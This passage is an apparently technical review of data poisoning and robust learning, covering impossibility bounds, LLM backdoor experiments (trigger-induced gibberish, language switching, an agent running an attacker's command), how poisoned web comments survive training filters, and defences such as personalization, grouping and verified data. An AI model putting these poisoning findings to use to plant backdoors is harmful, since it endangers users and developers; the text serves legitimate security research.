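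They conclude that securing these models will make them much less accurate, and that developers will not accept this loss while the market rewards accuracy. They therefore call for a moratorium on the large-scale deployment and commercialisation of large AI models. They also think regulators should presume that a model breaks the law until its developer proves otherwise.

### One hostile user in a thousand and a trillion parameters

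To give an order of magnitude, El-Mhamdi and colleagues take a model with d = 10¹² parameters and one hostile user in a thousand. They assume that honest users' vectors lie within a radius Δ of about √d, as they would if each entry had a size of about 1. The floor on the squared error is then

$$\left(\frac{f}{n-f}\right)^2\Delta^2 \approx 10^{-6}\cdot 10^{12} = 10^6 .$$

A million sounds disastrous, but it is a squared distance. The distance itself is 1,000, and the radius is a million, so the hostile users can force an error of a thousandth of the radius. For a model with one parameter and a radius of 1, the floor is 10⁻⁶, and the error is again a thousandth of the radius. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula and enters only through the assumption about Δ. (The paper's lower bound for privacy does contain d.)

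That assumption is hard to satisfy. Sampling noise alone can make honest vectors √d long, because each user has far less text than the model has parameters. But the hard case in the proof requires f honest users at the same point on the edge, and independent noise does not put them there. The average of 1,000 independent noise vectors is about 1/32 as long as a single one. The floor reaches 10⁶ only if a thousandth of the users share a real difference from everyone else that spans the whole range.

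How a shift of 1,000 affects the model's behaviour depends on how it is spread across the parameters. Spread evenly, it changes each parameter by 0.001. Concentrated, it can change a million parameters by 1 each and leave the rest unchanged, and a million parameters would make up most of Gboard's 2018 model. Distance is also a poor measure of harm, because reordering the neurons within a network's layers moves the parameters without changing any prediction. If the parameters are independent and have a typical size of 1, reordering can move them by about 1.4 million, 1,400 times as far as the attack does.

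Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, connect distance with loss. They show that if the loss is smooth and has a well-defined minimum, replacing a small share ε of the training data with poison moves the parameters in proportion to ε but raises the loss on clean data only in proportion to ε². In a direction where the loss has curvature h and the poison pulls with strength g, this means

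$$\text{shift} \approx \frac{\varepsilon g}{h}, \qquad \text{extra loss} \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2 g^2}{2h} .$$

If one direction has a hundredth of the curvature of another, the same poison moves the parameters 100 times as far along it. The extra loss is then 100 times as large, whereas moving that far in the more curved direction would make it 10,000 times as large. The parameters therefore shift most in the directions where moving a given distance raises the loss least.

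In their own training runs, the damage, measured by the rise in perplexity (how badly a model predicts text), grew with a fractional power of the poison rate rather than with its square. This power changed with model size and training length. Their explanation puts it between 1 and 2 for larger models, but relies on assumptions about training that they have not yet established. A poison rate of one in a thousand would then contribute a factor between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶, so the average damage would probably be small.

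### From every learning problem to one model

The step from learning to averaging concerns methods that must work for every loss and every set of users. A developer needs only one model that works on the text people actually write, and a hard case elsewhere does not prove that model insecure. El-Mhamdi and colleagues claim only that secure training is unlikely to be easier than secure mean estimation.

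Still, a language model does estimate a mean for each contested prompt. It has to learn what share of people would continue a sentence in a certain way, and a share is an average of zeros and ones. The lower bound applies to each share. With one hostile author in a thousand, the bound is an error of 0.05 percentage points, which is too small to notice. But as with rare inputs in federated learning, no guarantee is possible on a subject that only a thousandth of honest authors discuss, because the hostile authors can match their number if they all write about it.

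The premise about memorisation is weaker than it looks. According to *Position* (2026), a call for more research on how models change during training, a model has to see a text repeatedly before it can reproduce it word for word, and most training sequences leave no detectable trace. Apparent cases of memorisation after a single reading often turn out to be templates or common phrases. *Memory Dial* (2026) found that models recall frequent sequences better than rare ones, even when training pushes them to memorise more. These findings do not refute the weaker claim that accuracy requires learning from rare examples, because a model can fit a rare example without being able to reproduce it word for word. The poisoning bound depends on neither claim, only on the differences between users. Memorisation matters more for the privacy half of the paper.

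El-Mhamdi and colleagues also assume that a developer can usually trace each data point to the person who supplied it. This is true of phones and rating platforms. But a web page may contain an article by one author and comments by fifty, and one person may have written thousands of pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, note that the usual filters judge whole documents and do not separate the main text from what visitors have added. The numbers n and f then have no clear meaning, and the developer can count only documents or words. This gap in the argument makes its conclusion more plausible, because a learner loses protection when it merges all sources into one pool, as Konstantinov and colleagues showed.

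The theorem alone does not justify the call for a moratorium, because its lower bound is tiny when few authors are hostile. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add two claims whose strength depends on facts about the web and on values rather than on the mathematics. The first is that fake accounts are numerous, with Facebook removing billions of them in 2019 alone, and that generative models make them cheaper to run. The second is that many honest people also write abuse and misinformation that a model should not repeat, so even a perfect estimate of what honest people write would be a bad target.

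### How many poisoned documents are enough

Experiments on language models mostly test backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The usual amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. For each combination of model size and amount of text, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and repeated the training with three random seeds,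 for a total of 72 models.

Souly and colleagues tried to poison models so that they would produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

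They then resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, this time with poison that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training. The same held when they fine-tuned a chat model, that is, trained it further on a small, specialised dataset. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how often the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests.

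Earlier work had measured poison as a percentage of the training data, which made larger models look harder to attack because they are trained on more text. These results suggest that larger models are easier to attack, since training on more of the web gives an attacker more places to put the same number of documents. But the behaviours were simple, the largest model was small compared with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into a product.

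*SilentCall* (2026) confirms the main finding but not the number 250. It used poisoned examples to train an agent, a model that can operate software tools, to make hidden tool calls. Over 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. No attack succeeded with fewer than 750 examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Near this threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of whether the required number stays constant than the one by Souly and colleagues.

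*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found a case in which the number of poisoned examples does not by itself determine whether an attack succeeds. The poison consisted of lists of numbers, containing no German, written by a model instructed to answer in German. A model fine-tuned on these lists learned to answer in German when a prompt carried a particular user name. Without clean examples, even a twentyfold increase in poison produced at most 4% German answers, and adding clean data could strengthen the effect. The clean examples came with other names or none, which may have made the trigger easier to learn by showing the model that the name mattered.

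### Disagreement between people or rare patterns

None of these backdoor experiments varied how much honest authors differ. Honest authors almost never write the trigger phrase, so their gradients for the model's behavior after the trigger are all close to zero and barely differ. The attack would work just as well if all honest text came from one distribution. It also hardly changes the average loss on honest text, so (f, ε)-resilience does not exclude it. The experiments therefore show a danger that the impossibility theorem does not describe.

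These results do fit a simple account of rare patterns. If honest text never contains the trigger, a corpus 20 times as large still contains no evidence against the poison, and the attacker needs no more documents than before. For an ordinary question, the number of poisoned documents needed cannot stay constant. Suppose a corpus contains a million honest completions of the tennis sentence, half of them "Federer". Adding 250 that name someone else lowers Federer's share by about 0.01 percentage points. With 20 times as many honest completions, the attacker would need 20 times as many false ones for the same effect.

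Halder and colleagues find both cases in a regression model in which each example concerns only one parameter. If there are many examples per parameter, clean data dilute the poison for every parameter. If there are few, most parameters receive no poison, but those that do have too little clean data to outweigh it, so the overall damage depends on how many parameters the poison reaches. For one distribution of rare values, with the best possible limit on extreme data, dividing the poison rate by 100 divides the damage by 100 when there are many examples per parameter, but only by 10 when there are few.

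Differences between people matter again when a subject has some honest authors but not many, as in the dialect example. The closest experiment is by Graf and colleagues, who poisoned training data to make models favour one of two competing companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on 40 tokens per parameter and tested them on 20 comparisons that were not in the poisoned data. Without poison, the models favoured the attacker's chosen company in 52% to 55% of cases. With 0.001% of the training tokens poisoned, the share rose by 3 percentage points for the smallest model and by 11 for the largest.

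At a fixed share, the largest model was trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest, so the stronger effect fits the view that the number of poisoned tokens matters. It may also mean that larger models learn better from rare text. Graf and colleagues did not measure how much honest text compared the two companies or how divided it was, so we cannot tell how much of the effect came from disagreement in that text and how much from its rarity. Repetition probably also contributed. Each experiment drew on only 40 short passages, so each passage would have to appear about 250 times to fill 0.001% of the largest model's training text.

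### What later training removes

After training a language model on web text, developers usually fine-tune it on example conversations and often train it further on preferences or tasks. El-Mhamdi and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning reduces harm but offers little guarantee. Later measurements have given mixed results.

Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models on clean conversations. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to the preference for the attacker's favourite, before and after fine-tuning.

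| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before | After | 0.1% poison, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the higher rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest about 14%, so larger models seem to lose the effect of this kind of poison more easily.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite for a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, then gave each model clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. When the trigger was one that can occur in ordinary requests, the model with 0.6 billion parameters ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of test prompts, the 1.7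 billion model on 51.9% and the 4 billion model on 92.7%. The largest model's rate was already 92.0% after fine-tuning, so preference training and reinforcement learning did not reduce it. When the trigger was a rare string, that model's final rate was only 10.5%.

The 92.7% rate is for at least one success in 32 attempts, which is compatible with success in only about 8% of single attempts, though one success may be all the attacker needs. Ordinary tests would not reveal the problem, because the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean model, and almost never ran the command without the trigger. All three model sizes were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment does not test whether a constant number of poisoned documents is enough as the corpus grows. At the lowest poisoning rate tested, 0.0005% or about 500,000 tokens, the largest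 model still ran the command for some prompts.

The difference between the two studies may come from what the models learn from clean examples. Conversations about many subjects can change how a model compares companies in general, but they hardly affect what it does after a trigger that never appears in them. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues saw their language-switching backdoor fade slowly during further training on clean text. The speed depended on how the poison had been distributed, in a way they could not explain.

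### What filters remove

Poisoned text can affect a model only if it reaches the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would do so. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and detected comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages and ran these through the filters of Dolma 3, an openly documented training corpus. In 71.9% of cases, the comment survived the conversion from web page to plain text. Rules about length, repetition and symbols then kept 28.8% of these pages, a language filter kept 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of what was left. Together, the three filters kept 5.5%.

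The overall chance of inclusion is therefore about 0.13%. By their estimate, an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to place 250 documents. The filters make the attack harder by discarding almost everything, including honest pages. Only 7.2% of the pages with their original comments survived. If 1% of comment pages were poisoned before filtering, about 0.8% of the remaining pages would be poisoned afterwards. These figures apply to one set of filters, and other developers' filters may behave differently.

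Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In the same study, rewriting removed poison made of nonsense or repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the false claims survived, since a false claim in normal prose looks like any other opinion.

A stricter filter would have to look for text that differs from the rest, and honest minorities write such text too. The language filter in Dolma 3 keeps a page only if it estimates a probability above 0.65 that the page is in English, and quality filters often score how closely a page resembles Wikipedia or educational material. People who write in a dialect or mix two languages are more likely to fail such tests. Graf and colleagues did not measure how much honest text is lost this way. The two-case argument explains why a filter cannot avoid the loss by looking at the text alone, since a few hundred unusual pages on a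 rare subject may be an attack or everything a small community has written.

Removing the honest pages can even increase the poison's influence. Suppose 1,000 honest pages and 250 poisoned ones use a certain dialect. An attacker can check pages against publicly available filters beforehand, while honest authors have no reason to. If a tenth of the honest pages and half of the poisoned ones pass the filters, 100 honest pages and 125 poisoned ones remain, and the poisoned share rises from 20% to 56%. Graf and colleagues similarly point out that an attacker needs fewer pages to dominate a language with little text online.

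Halder and colleagues calculate this trade-off for their regression model, where a cut-off τ limits the influence of extreme data. With plenty of data and the distribution of rare values used above, the error is of the form

$$\left(\frac{A}{\tau} + B\,\varepsilon\,\tau\right)^2 ,$$

where the first term comes from lost honest information and the second from poison. With A = B = 1 and one example in 10,000 poisoned, the best cut-off is 100 and the error is 0.0004. A cut-off of 10 nearly eliminates the poison's contribution, but the error is 25 times as large because the model loses what rare honest examples would have taught it. A cut-off of 1,000 is equally bad, this time because it admits too much poison.

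Graf and colleagues suggest filters that use a text's origin as well as its content. A developer could process comments separately from the main text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare copies of a page from different dates and flag what visitors have added. This would restore part of the missing record of who wrote what. But it would also give less weight to honest people whose only public writing is in comment sections.

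## Ways round the limit: personal models, groups, trusted data and verified users

A filter that considers where a text comes from uses information that the server is assumed to lack in the two-case argument. That argument applies when the server must produce one model for the average honest user and has no information about who is honest. Changing either condition can lower the error floor or remove it. The operator can give users their own models, use a method that returns several answers instead of one, or learn something about which users to trust.

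### Personal models

Hostile users cannot harm a model that a phone trains only on its owner's data, but such a model is poor if the owner has typed little. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, study the range between training alone and sharing everything. User i looks for the model that minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_i(\theta) + \lambda\,L_H(\theta) ,$$

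where $L_i$ is the loss on the user's own data, $L_H$ is the average loss of the honest users, and λ is the level of collaboration, from 0 (alone) to 1 (a common model).

Estimating a mean shows how to choose λ. The average of a user's own m data points has an expected squared error of σ²/m. The output of a robust aggregation rule has a different error, E, with two sources. The honest average lies at some distance D from this user's true mean, and hostile users can shift the output. The robustness coefficient κ limits the squared shift to κ times the spread of the honest users' averages, which is τ² + σ²/m if their true means have variance τ². Together,

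$$E = D^2 + \kappa\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\right) .$$

If these errors are independent, a mixture that gives the others the weight λ has the expected squared error (1 − λ)²σ²/m + λ²E. This is smallest at

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma^2/m}{\sigma^2/m + E} .$$

Allouah and colleagues use a bound that does not assume independence and is three times as large, but it gives the same λ* when there are many users. The table applies the formula to the population in their simulation, which has 600 users, σ = 15 and τ = 2. The values are for a user at a typical distance from the average (D = τ), with the smallest possible κ.

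| Hostile users | Data points per user | Best λ | Error alone | Error at best λ | Error at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.74 | 11.25 | 2.95 | 4.00 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.59 | 11.25 | 4.61 | 7.81 |
| 150 | 20 | 0.49 | 11.25 | 5.72 | 11.63 |
| 150 | 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.1125 | 0.1104 | 6.06 |

With 150 hostile users, relying entirely on other users' data is slightly worse than using only one's own, but the best mixture of the two halves the error. The simulation gave the same result when the hostile users reversed the sign of their values. With 2,000 data points per user, the error of a personal estimate is close to zero, so it has no lower limit above zero. But the best mixture then reduces the error by only 2%.

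For classifiers, the best level of collaboration is roughly

$$\lambda^* \approx \frac{\sqrt{P/m} - \Phi}{\delta G^2} ,$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1 and leaving out constants and logarithms. P measures the complexity of the class of models, and Φ limits how much a model's loss can differ between this user and the average honest user. If P = 10 and m = 1,000, users for whom Φ is above 0.1 should train alone even if nobody is hostile. Allouah and colleagues tested this with 20 users on handwritten digits and on a dataset for detecting phishing websites. When data were scarce and three or six users were hostile, intermediate levels of λ worked best on the digits. With nine hostile users, the common model's accuracy fell below 50%, although it used nearest-neighbour mixing and a trimmed mean.

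The method takes much more computation than training one shared model, because every user trains a separate model and needs everyone else's gradients for it. With 500 phones, each step takes about 250,000 gradients instead of 500. The experimental results also use the λ that turned out to work best. A real user would have to estimate it, and the users who most need help have the least data to estimate it from.

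### Groups of similar users

Users can learn from others like them, as a Federer fan might learn from other Federer fans but not from Nadal fans. *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning* (Werner, He and colleagues, 2023) does this by grouping users by their gradients. In each round, a user sends their current model to all the others, who return their gradients for it. The user then estimates the centre of the gradients similar to their own, starting from their own gradient. The method keeps gradients within a certain radius of the current estimate and replaces any outside it with the estimate itself, so that they don't pull the estimate towards them. It then averages all of these to get a new estimate and repeats the step.

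Suppose the members of a group share one distribution, their gradients have variance σ² and different groups' centres are at least a distance Δ apart. The squared error of the estimated centre is then at most of order

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n_g} + \frac{\sigma^3}{\Delta} + \delta\,\sigma\Delta ,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of honest users in the group. The first term is sampling error, the second is the cost of not knowing who belongs to the group, and the third is the damage from hostile users. All three vanish as users compute gradients from more data, because σ then shrinks. Grouping thus restores the advantage of i.i.d. data within each group. The guarantee requires well-separated groups and a hostile fraction no larger than a constant times the group's share of all users.

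Hostile users can join a group by sending gradients just inside the radius. The radius has to include members, who are about σ from the centre, and exclude other groups at a distance of Δ. Werner and colleagues set it at about √(σΔ), apart from a factor for the group's size. With σ = 1 and Δ = 100, the radius is about 10, so a hostile user's gradient ten standard deviations from the centre would still count in full. Attackers can also concentrate on one group. If ten of 100 users are hostile and all join a group with ten honest members, they make up half of that group.

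Hostile users can also form a group of their own, but this does little harm to users with enough data. In the dialect example, ten honest and ten hostile users want different values for the same parameter. An honest user can tell from their own text which group to join. The server doesn't have that text, so it still cannot determine which group's model to offer a newcomer.

Werner and colleagues tested their method on MNIST with four groups of 75 users. In one task, each group saw the digits rotated by a different angle. In the other, each group used different labels for the same digits, so honest users contradicted each other. Experiments on robust rules rarely include such contradictions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

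| Method | Rotated digits | Conflicting labels |
|---|---|---|
| Each user alone | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| One common model | 46.6 | 22.2 |
| Personal models tied to a common one (Ditto) | 62.0 | 61.7 |
| Groups found by the method | 75.4 | 77.0 |
| True groups known in advance | 84.7 | 85.1 |

The method beat training alone by 4.1 and 1.8 points. Knowing the true groups would have raised those gains to 13.4 and 9.9. Part of the shortfall may have arisen because the experimenters, to save computation, randomly divided the 300 users into 16 subsets and looked for groups only within each subset. Ditto did worse than training alone because it pulled all users towards an average that suited none of them. The experimenters had fixed the strength of this pull because tuning would have reduced it to zero.

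Another test had 50 honest and 50 hostile users in each group. The method still reached high accuracy when the hostile users sent huge or reversed gradients, while plain averaging did much worse. But such gradients are easy to exclude, and the test did not include attackers who stay just inside the radius.

The method needs about n² messages per step, and users see each other's models and gradients. Methods that group users by their losses need fewer messages but can get stuck. For example, suppose two users have the losses (x + 0.5)² and (x − 0.5)², and the server offers them models at −1.5 and 0. Both choose 0, where their gradients cancel, so neither model ever moves. A version of the method that compares running averages of gradients needs only n messages, but requires stronger assumptions about how similar group members are. The theory for both versions assumes that all members of a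 group have the same best model, which fails if people's tastes vary gradually instead of falling into separate groups.

### Several answers instead of one

In the example with 90 users at −1 and ten at +1, the server knows that ten users are hostile, so the honest mean could be any of 11 values from −1 to −0.778. A single answer can be wrong by 0.111, but a list of all 11 values is certain to contain the right one. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant developed this idea, called list-decodable learning, in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) for cases in which most of the data may be hostile.

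Let h = 1 − δ be the honest fraction. If h is below one half, the hostile users can imitate the honest data around a different centre. But each imitation needs about as many points as the honest data, so there can be only about 1/h well-separated candidates. For data with variance at most σ² in every direction, Charikar and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can return a short list with at least one estimate within about σ/√h of the true mean, ignoring logarithmic factors. If 90% of the data are hostile, h is 0.1 and this distance is about 3.2σ.

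Honest users who differ from each other can increase σ, so the bound may be useless for their overall average. In the divided tennis population, the average share for "Federer" is 50%, far from any individual user's share. The method is more useful if we treat each camp in turn as the honest data and everyone else as noise. Charikar and colleagues use this approach to separate mixed groups, even when some data are hostile, if the groups' centres are at least about σ/√h apart. In this case, h is the smallest group's share of the data. The list then describes the camps instead of the average. It can also contain false camps, because a hostile 90% can form nine groups as large and consistent as the honest one.

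Greater accuracy requires a much longer list. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, studied honest data that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in every direction. To include an answer within a distance a of the true mean, the list needs a length of

$$L = \exp\left(\Theta\!\left(\frac{\log^2(1/h)}{a^2}\right)\right) ,$$

where Θ stands for a constant factor in the exponent. The length does not depend on the number of dimensions. If h = 1/4 and the constant is 1, the list has about 7 entries for a = 1, about 2,000 for a = 0.5 and about 10⁸³ for a = 0.1.

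### A small set of trusted data

To choose from a list of candidates, Charikar and colleagues suggest using a small set of verified data from the honest distribution, which they call semi-verified learning. They expect the number of verified points needed to choose among L candidates to grow only with log L. Conversely, if k verified points are enough to learn something, an algorithm can draw random sets of k untrusted points and learn from each. If a fraction h of the points is honest, a set is entirely honest with probability hᵏ, so about (1/h)ᵏ sets should include a good one. For h = 0.1 and k = 3, that is 1,000 sets.

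Chen and colleagues show how much this can reduce the need for verified data. With h = 1/4, a = 0.5 and all constants set to 1, choosing from the list takes about 31 verified points. Estimating the mean of 1.4 million parameters equally well from verified data alone would take about 5.6 million points. But the amount of untrusted data the method needs grows as a power of the number of parameters and exponentially with the length of the list. In this example, the length of the list alone raises the requirement above 10⁸⁰⁰ points, so the method is possible in principle but impractical for a large model.

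Verified data can also settle the two-case argument. If the ten users at +1 are honest, they make up a ninth of all honest users, so a random sample of 26 verified honest users would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If they are all hostile, the sample would include none. When only one honest user in a thousand has data on a subject, the same confidence requires about 3,000 verified users. The sample must also represent all honest users, because a company that verifies only its own employees' data may mistake honest users who differ from them for attackers.

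*A Data Prism* (2017) uses verified data to identify which group to learn about, so differences between groups need not prevent learning. It gives the example of a large medical database that doesn't record who has a certain genetic mutation. Data from a small number of people known to have the mutation can be enough to draw conclusions about all the carriers in the database, as long as carriers are not too rare.

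The approach also works for some crowd-sourced labels. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) proves that a learner can find a threshold rule, such as "positive above 7", even when most workers are hostile. The other workers may make mistakes but must all be trying to apply the same rule, so the result does not cover differences of opinion.

### Known differences in reliability

Operators often know more about some sources than others. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, assume that each data point has its own known probability of being corrupt. For data within a radius r, the best achievable squared error is of order

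$$r^2\,\min_t\left(\frac{1}{N(t)} + t^2\right) ,$$

where N(t) is the number of points whose probability of corruption is at most t. The first part is the sampling error of an average over those points. The second is the damage that the corrupt ones among them can do.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 points with a 1% risk of corruption and 100,000 with a 20% risk. Using only the safer points gives an error of 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011, while using all of them gives about 0.04, 36 times as much. If there were only ten safer points, their sampling error alone would be 0.1, and using everything would be better. Chaudhuri and colleagues show that choosing the best cut-off for risk and averaging the points below it is optimal up to a constant factor. Gradually reducing the weight of riskier points can work better in practice. In their simulations with artificial data, both methods beat standard robust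 estimators that treat all points alike.

The operator only needs to know the corruption rates up to a constant factor, and can often estimate them from past performance. But an attacker who knows this can behave well at first to earn a good record. The theory also assumes that the honest data are i.i.d. Suppose half of the honest users live in a country with many fake accounts, and that these honest users write "Nadal" while the other half write "Federer". Discarding that country's data protects against the fake accounts, but it raises the estimated share of "Federer" from 50% to 100%.

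### Verified identity

A small group of hostile people can gain more influence by opening many accounts. Suppose a service has 990 honest users and ten hostile ones. With one account each, the hostile users hold 1% of accounts, and the unavoidable error in estimating a share, such as the frequency of "Federer", is 0.5 percentage points. If each hostile user runs 50 accounts, together they hold a third of all accounts and the error rises to 25 points. An identity check, or a proof of personhood (evidence that each account belongs to a different human being), would prevent this.

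According to Farhadkhani and colleagues, learning safely from users arguably requires training only on cryptographically signed data, which provably come from a known source. Signatures would also preserve the record of who sent what, but they would not show that the sender is honest. Farhadkhani and colleagues add that even authentic users have reasons to misrepresent their views, for example to influence what a system recommends to others.

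Identity checks reduce δ but leave G and B unchanged. In the dialect example, ten real people who lie are still enough to defeat every method. The checks may even make subjects with few honest contributors easier to attack, because some of those contributors may stay away if they lack documents or have reason to fear being identified.

### Why privacy gets in the way

Most of these remedies need information about individual users, which federated learning often hides on purpose. Secure aggregation, for example, prevents the server from comparing updates, forming groups or checking one update against trusted data. Cryptography can in principle still allow comparisons. Each phone could split its update into two random-looking parts and send one to each of two servers, which would together compute the distances between users' updates without either server learning any individual update.

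*Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such method took 14,840 seconds, about four hours, for a single training round with 32 users. At that speed, 3,000 rounds, the length of Gboard's 2018 training run, would take about 17 months. In the paper's faster method, both servers multiply the updates by the same random matrix, which leaves fewer values in each update but roughly preserves the distances between updates. With n users and d values per update, the number of secret multiplications falls from order n²d to n² log n. The paper reports much shorter running times and almost the same robustness. Because the distances are only approximate, some hostile updates may pass the filter, so the method also limits the magnitude of the updates it accepts. It still requires two servers that do not collude.

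Differential privacy protects a user by adding random noise, so that the published results would be almost equally likely if that user's data were different. If phones add the noise themselves, it increases the spread of honest updates, which makes malicious updates harder to distinguish from them. For example, Gboard limits the length of an update to 5, which keeps the spread at or below 25. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 1.4 million parameters would add 140 to that spread.

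If the server adds the noise after combining the updates, attackers cannot hide in it, but users must trust the server with their individual updates. The amount of noise needed then depends on how much one user can change the result. With 51 users at +1 and 50 at −1, one user switching from +1 to −1 moves the median by 2, and the noise must be large enough to hide that change. The same switch moves the mean by only 2/101 and moves a trimmed mean that drops ten values at each end by 2/81, so trimming needs only slightly more noise than plain averaging.

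Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, calculated the combined cost of privacy and robustness. Let ε measure how much one user's entire dataset may affect the published results (a smaller ε means stricter privacy), and let p be a small probability by which the guarantee may be exceeded. For any method that is both private and robust, there are honest users for whom the squared length of the average honest gradient stays at least of order

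$$\frac fn\,G^2 + \left(1+\frac fn\right)\frac{d\,G^2\log(1/p)}{\varepsilon^2\,(n-f)^2} .$$

The first term is the error floor caused by differences between users. The second is the error added by privacy protection, which hostile users multiply by 1 + f/n. The table shows both terms as multiples of G², leaving out constants, when a tenth of users are hostile, d = 1.4 million, ε is close to 1 and p = 10⁻⁸.

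| Users | Floor from hostile users | Cost of privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.0035 |

Adding users therefore reduces the error that privacy adds, but not the error floor. Adding more data per user reduces neither, because in the worst case each user holds m copies of the same data point.

Xiang and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes close to this bound. Each user sends a running average of their gradients, and the server mixes it with the previous round's published result before applying a trimmed mean. Giving the previous result weight β multiplies the differences between users by 1 − β, and the server can reduce the noise accordingly. For losses with curvature of at least μ, the remaining error matches the lower bound up to constants and a factor of L/μ, where L is the largest curvature. For the privacy part to match, G must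 also be comparable to the largest possible gradient. Neural network losses have no such minimum curvature, so a gap remains between the algorithm's error bound and the lower bound.

The algorithm's guarantee assumes a trusted server and requires B² to be at most 1/(600κ). Even with the smallest possible κ for ten hostile users in 100, B must be below 0.12, so the guarantee excludes cases like the dialect example. But trusting the server greatly reduces the effect of hostile users on the main privacy term. They multiply it by about 1 + f/n, compared with about 1 + f in an earlier method that protects users from the server itself. With 100 hostile users among 1,000, the factor is 1.1 instead of 101.

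In experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 1,000 users, 250 of them hostile, each user held only two classes of images. Several robust rules worked well without privacy noise, though not as well as plain averaging with no attackers. With the noise, only the trimmed mean and centred clipping reached useful accuracy in this framework, and the trimmed mean did best. The geometric median and the median for each parameter failed because one user can change either median too much.
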